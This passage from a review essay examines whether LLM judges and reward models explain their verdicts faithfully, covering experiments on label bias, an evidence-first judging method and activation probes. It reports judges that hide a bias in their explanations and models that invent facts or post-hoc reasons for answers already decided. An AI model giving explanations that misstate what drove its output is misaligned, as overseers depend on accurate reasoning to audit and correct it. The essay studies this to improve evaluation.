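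On creative texts, the shift towards newer dates ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Four of the six judges never mentioned the date, and the other two mentioned it in at most 5 per cent of explanations. On factual questions, GPT-4o shifted by 30 points and never mentioned the date. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46 and 57 per cent of explanations but were no less influenced by it, shifting by 37 and 32 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier and smaller version of the experiment, found no mention of the labels.

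These results are good evidence that explanations can hide a bias. They are weaker evidence about reward models that reason first, because Marioriyad and colleagues told the judges to output the selected response and then a reason, and an explanation written after the verdict can't have caused it. Reasoning before choosing might lead a judge to treat the date as irrelevant, or it might produce a better case for the newer response.

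### Five ways to label the same two summaries

In May 2026, Tapwal and colleagues compared judges that explain their verdicts afterwards with judges that follow set criteria or collect evidence first. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of summaries. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should win. Two annotators checked 100 pairs. One called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

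The judge saw the same texts under five conditions:

- hidden: no labels
- true: summary 1 carries the label of a language model and summary 2 that of an older, extractive program
- inverted: the two labels change places
- placebo: the labels look credible but carry no information
- corrected: the judge decides with inverted labels, then learns the true ones and may revise its verdict

"True" is a loose term for the paraphrased pairs, since a language model wrote both.

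To measure the effect on verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compare each labelled condition with the hidden one. They count increases in the share of verdicts for the response that the label favours, for the other response, and for a tie:

label anchoring = increase towards the favoured response / sum of all three increases

Label anchoring counts any decrease as zero. Gemma-2-9B, told to judge by set criteria, chose summary 1 in 97 of 1,000 comparisons without labels and in 680 with true labels. Its choices of summary 2 rose from 63 to 105, and ties fell. Label anchoring is therefore 0.583 / (0.583 + 0.042), or 0.93. The measure gives the direction of a change but not its size, so the absolute shifts are easier to interpret. With the evidence-first method, the same model's choices rose from 34 to 39 for summary 1 and from 29 to 36 for summary 2, which gives 0.42, although only about a dozen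 verdicts in a thousand had moved.

The next table gives the number of times in 1,000 that the judges chose summary 1, as a range over the five models.

| Method | Hidden | True | Inverted | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, then explanation | 460–550 | 750–1,000 | 750–1,000 | 230–1,000 |
| Set criteria | 97–206 | 660–920 | 645–898 | 127–880 |
| Evidence first | 34–93 | 39–90 | 39–91 | 39–97 |

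Labels had a large effect on the first two methods and almost none on the third. The inverted column is puzzling because a judge that favours the "language model" label should switch to summary 2 when the labels are swapped, but the judges kept choosing summary 1. The main text presents this as evidence that direct verdicts resisted the misleading labels, while the appendix presents it as strong anchoring. If the judges did see inverted labels, the counts suggest that labels of either kind pushed them towards summary 1, which would be a different bias from trust in language models.

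In the corrected condition, judges that gave direct verdicts changed 76 to 85 per cent of them when given the true labels. Mistral-7B changed 76 per cent, although it had chosen summary 1 every time, whether the labels were true or inverted. A correction may prompt a judge to change its verdict, so these changes don't establish which label the judge had been following. The results show that irrelevant labels changed many verdicts, but not exactly how.

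Tapwal and colleagues measured changes in the explanations only where the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

explanation drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The paper reports drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 for every model, on a scale where identical explanations score 0 and exact opposites score 1. Taken literally, these scores imply a cosine similarity of around −0.5 or lower, which would be strange for two explanations of the same choice. They may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines as a measure. A second measure is the share of explanations whose wording is closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label. It reached about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and stayed below about 0.10 for three of the other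 models. The paper gives no matching figures for explanations written without labels, so it's unclear how much of this the labels caused.

### Evidence before preference

The evidence-first method, called Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It may not state a preference.
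2. The notes become final, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the justification has to refer to the notes.

Judges using this method changed only 5 to 22 per cent of their verdicts after learning the true labels. Padding also swayed them less. When Tapwal and colleagues lengthened one summary with redundant text, these judges chose it at most 2 percentage points more often, compared with 4 to 11 points for judges giving direct verdicts and 9 to 14 for judges given set criteria. Criteria alone made judges more biased, perhaps because a judge can count padding as completeness. The criteria-only method is called "structured chain-of-thought", but its printed prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so those judges may not have written any reasoning first.

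Much of the evidence-first judges' stability comes from declaring ties, which they did in 82 to 94 per cent of comparisons in every condition. Ties were usually correct here, and the direct method never declared one. But a judge that always declared a tie would pass every label test and be useless as a reward model. Tapwal and colleagues don't compare the three methods on pairs with a clear winner, which would test whether the evidence-first judges can still identify it.

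Fixing the notes also doesn't force the judge to use them. In the printed prompt, the judge still has both summaries and their labels while it scores, and only an instruction tells it to rely on the notes. Hiding the summaries during scoring would enforce that instruction, but with the same risk to accuracy as hiding the response from CLoud's reward head.

### Why stability is only a proxy

Tapwal and colleagues call stability under irrelevant cues necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It isn't sufficient for causal faithfulness either. In the pens example, a judge that always picks the neater layout will give the same verdicts and the same explanations about arithmetic under every authorship label, but the explanations will be false because layout decided the verdicts. The stability test also covers only the cues that someone thought to try.

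Stability is also not necessary for causal faithfulness. If a judge writes "I prefer A because an expert wrote it" and switches to B when the expert label moves, the judge is biased but its explanation is accurate. Marioriyad and colleagues allow for this by checking whether the judge mentions the cue. Stability is desirable in a reward model, but it mostly measures whether the verdict depends on the right things, not whether the rationale describes what the verdict depends on.

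### Preferences that the verdict leaves out

Another approach is to examine a language model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied activations in 64 open models that score or compare responses. The main experiment used 50 judges and the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the response that looks better on the surface is worse.

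For each judge, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human preference from the judge's activations. They did not change the judge. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter response | 79.9% |
| Probe on activations | 84.6% |
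| Probe, after removing nine surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The gap between 45.6 and 84.6 per cent overstates how much information about quality was in the judges' activations but not in their verdicts. Unlike the judges, the probe was trained on human labels from this benchmark, where length alone is nearly enough to predict the label. The fairer comparison is between 68.6 and 50.7 per cent, since the features removed include length, position and formatting. It suggests that the activations do contain some information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect. There was almost nothing to recover on JudgeBench, where length is almost useless as a guide. The probe scored 54.8 per cent there, and the averaged verdicts scored 54.5.

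Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about such information. The first is that it is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict the human preference from the judge's activations. The second is that these activations can change the verdict, which researchers can show by editing them while the judge runs. The third is that the judge used the information to reach its verdict without any editing, which neither test establishes.

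They tested the effect of edits on 41 judges. In one test, they ran the judge on a pair of responses in both orders, copied activations from the swapped run into the original, and checked whether the verdict flipped. It typically began to flip when they copied activations at 58 per cent of the network's depth, although the verdict could be read directly from the activations only at about 91 per cent. In another test, they switched off the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) most responsible for position bias. This cut the bias by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

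They claim only that the information is decodable and that edits can change the verdict. An edit shows the effect of replacing activations, not which of the original activations the judge relied on. Copying a whole layer's activations also changes far more than the signal the probe found. How early in the network a judge's verdict flipped had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much its probe improved on its verdicts, so the two kinds of evidence may concern different parts of the computation.

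A judge's written answers can also show a gap between what it is able to recognise and what decides its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that check claims against evidence and may answer that the evidence conflicts. When it did conflict, the judges often declared the claim supported or refuted instead. In a fresh conversation, two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong in this way.

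### Judges that answered without reasoning

The judges in *Opening LLM Judges* apparently wrote no rationales before their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't say so outright or print their prompts, but they define the verdict as the model's probabilities over the possible answers, and their compute table lists one pass through the network per item. Writing a rationale would take one pass per token. Even the panel's reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B, apparently wrote no rationales, though they normally write long chains of thought. One appendix table lists a value of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which may mean that the judges had reached most verdicts before reasoning, but the paper doesn't explain the test.

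These results don't show that a reward model's rationale is fake. A judge that must answer immediately may fail to use information it would have written out if it had reasoned first. Reasoning before the verdict could narrow the gap, which would fit the gains Jayarao and colleagues found from turning thinking on.

In a judge that reasons, the probe would also need to read activations at a different point. Bai and colleagues found that rationales usually end by naming the better response, so activations at the end will reflect that statement. It would be more useful to read them before the first word of the rationale. If a probe could already predict the verdict there, and editing those activations changed both the verdict and the arguments, the rationale would seem to justify a choice already made.

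*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) intervened on the activations of general models answering questions. Probes could predict the final answer from the activations before the chain of thought began, and pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found made the models change their answers. Some then invented facts to support the new answer, and others reasoned from true premises to a conclusion that didn't follow. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) studied judge models. In four of them, activations from before the verdict predicted whether it would change when the two responses swapped places. The paper doesn't claim that the judges used this information.

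### The missing test on trained reward models

Apparently no one has published an intervention test on the rationales of a reward model trained by reinforcement learning, such as RM-R1, J1 or DeepSeek-GRM. The replacement test above would be fairly easy to run on any such model with open weights, because the experimenter only has to supply the rationale and let the model generate the rest of its output.

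The closest experiments change the response rather than the written reasons. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and tests them with edits. If the explanation is that bold type raises the score, one edit adds bold type to the lower-scoring response and another removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes the full test if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The same procedure could test a reason from the reward model's own rationale, though a rewrite that adds one feature may change others by accident. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing steps from solutions substantially changed how reward models ranked them. This shows that reward models respond to the completeness of a solution trace, but not whether any reasons they write determine their scores.

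Evidence from other models is somewhat concerning. *RFEval* (2026) inserted contrary reasoning into the output of large reasoning models and found that training in the style of reinforcement learning can make their reasoning less faithful, even when their answers are accurate. Outcome-only training also worsened the reasons given by Wang and colleagues' judge, while barely lowering the reward for its verdicts. We would expect this if the verdicts depended little on the reasons, but the judge could also have relied on crude reasons that happened to work on the training data.
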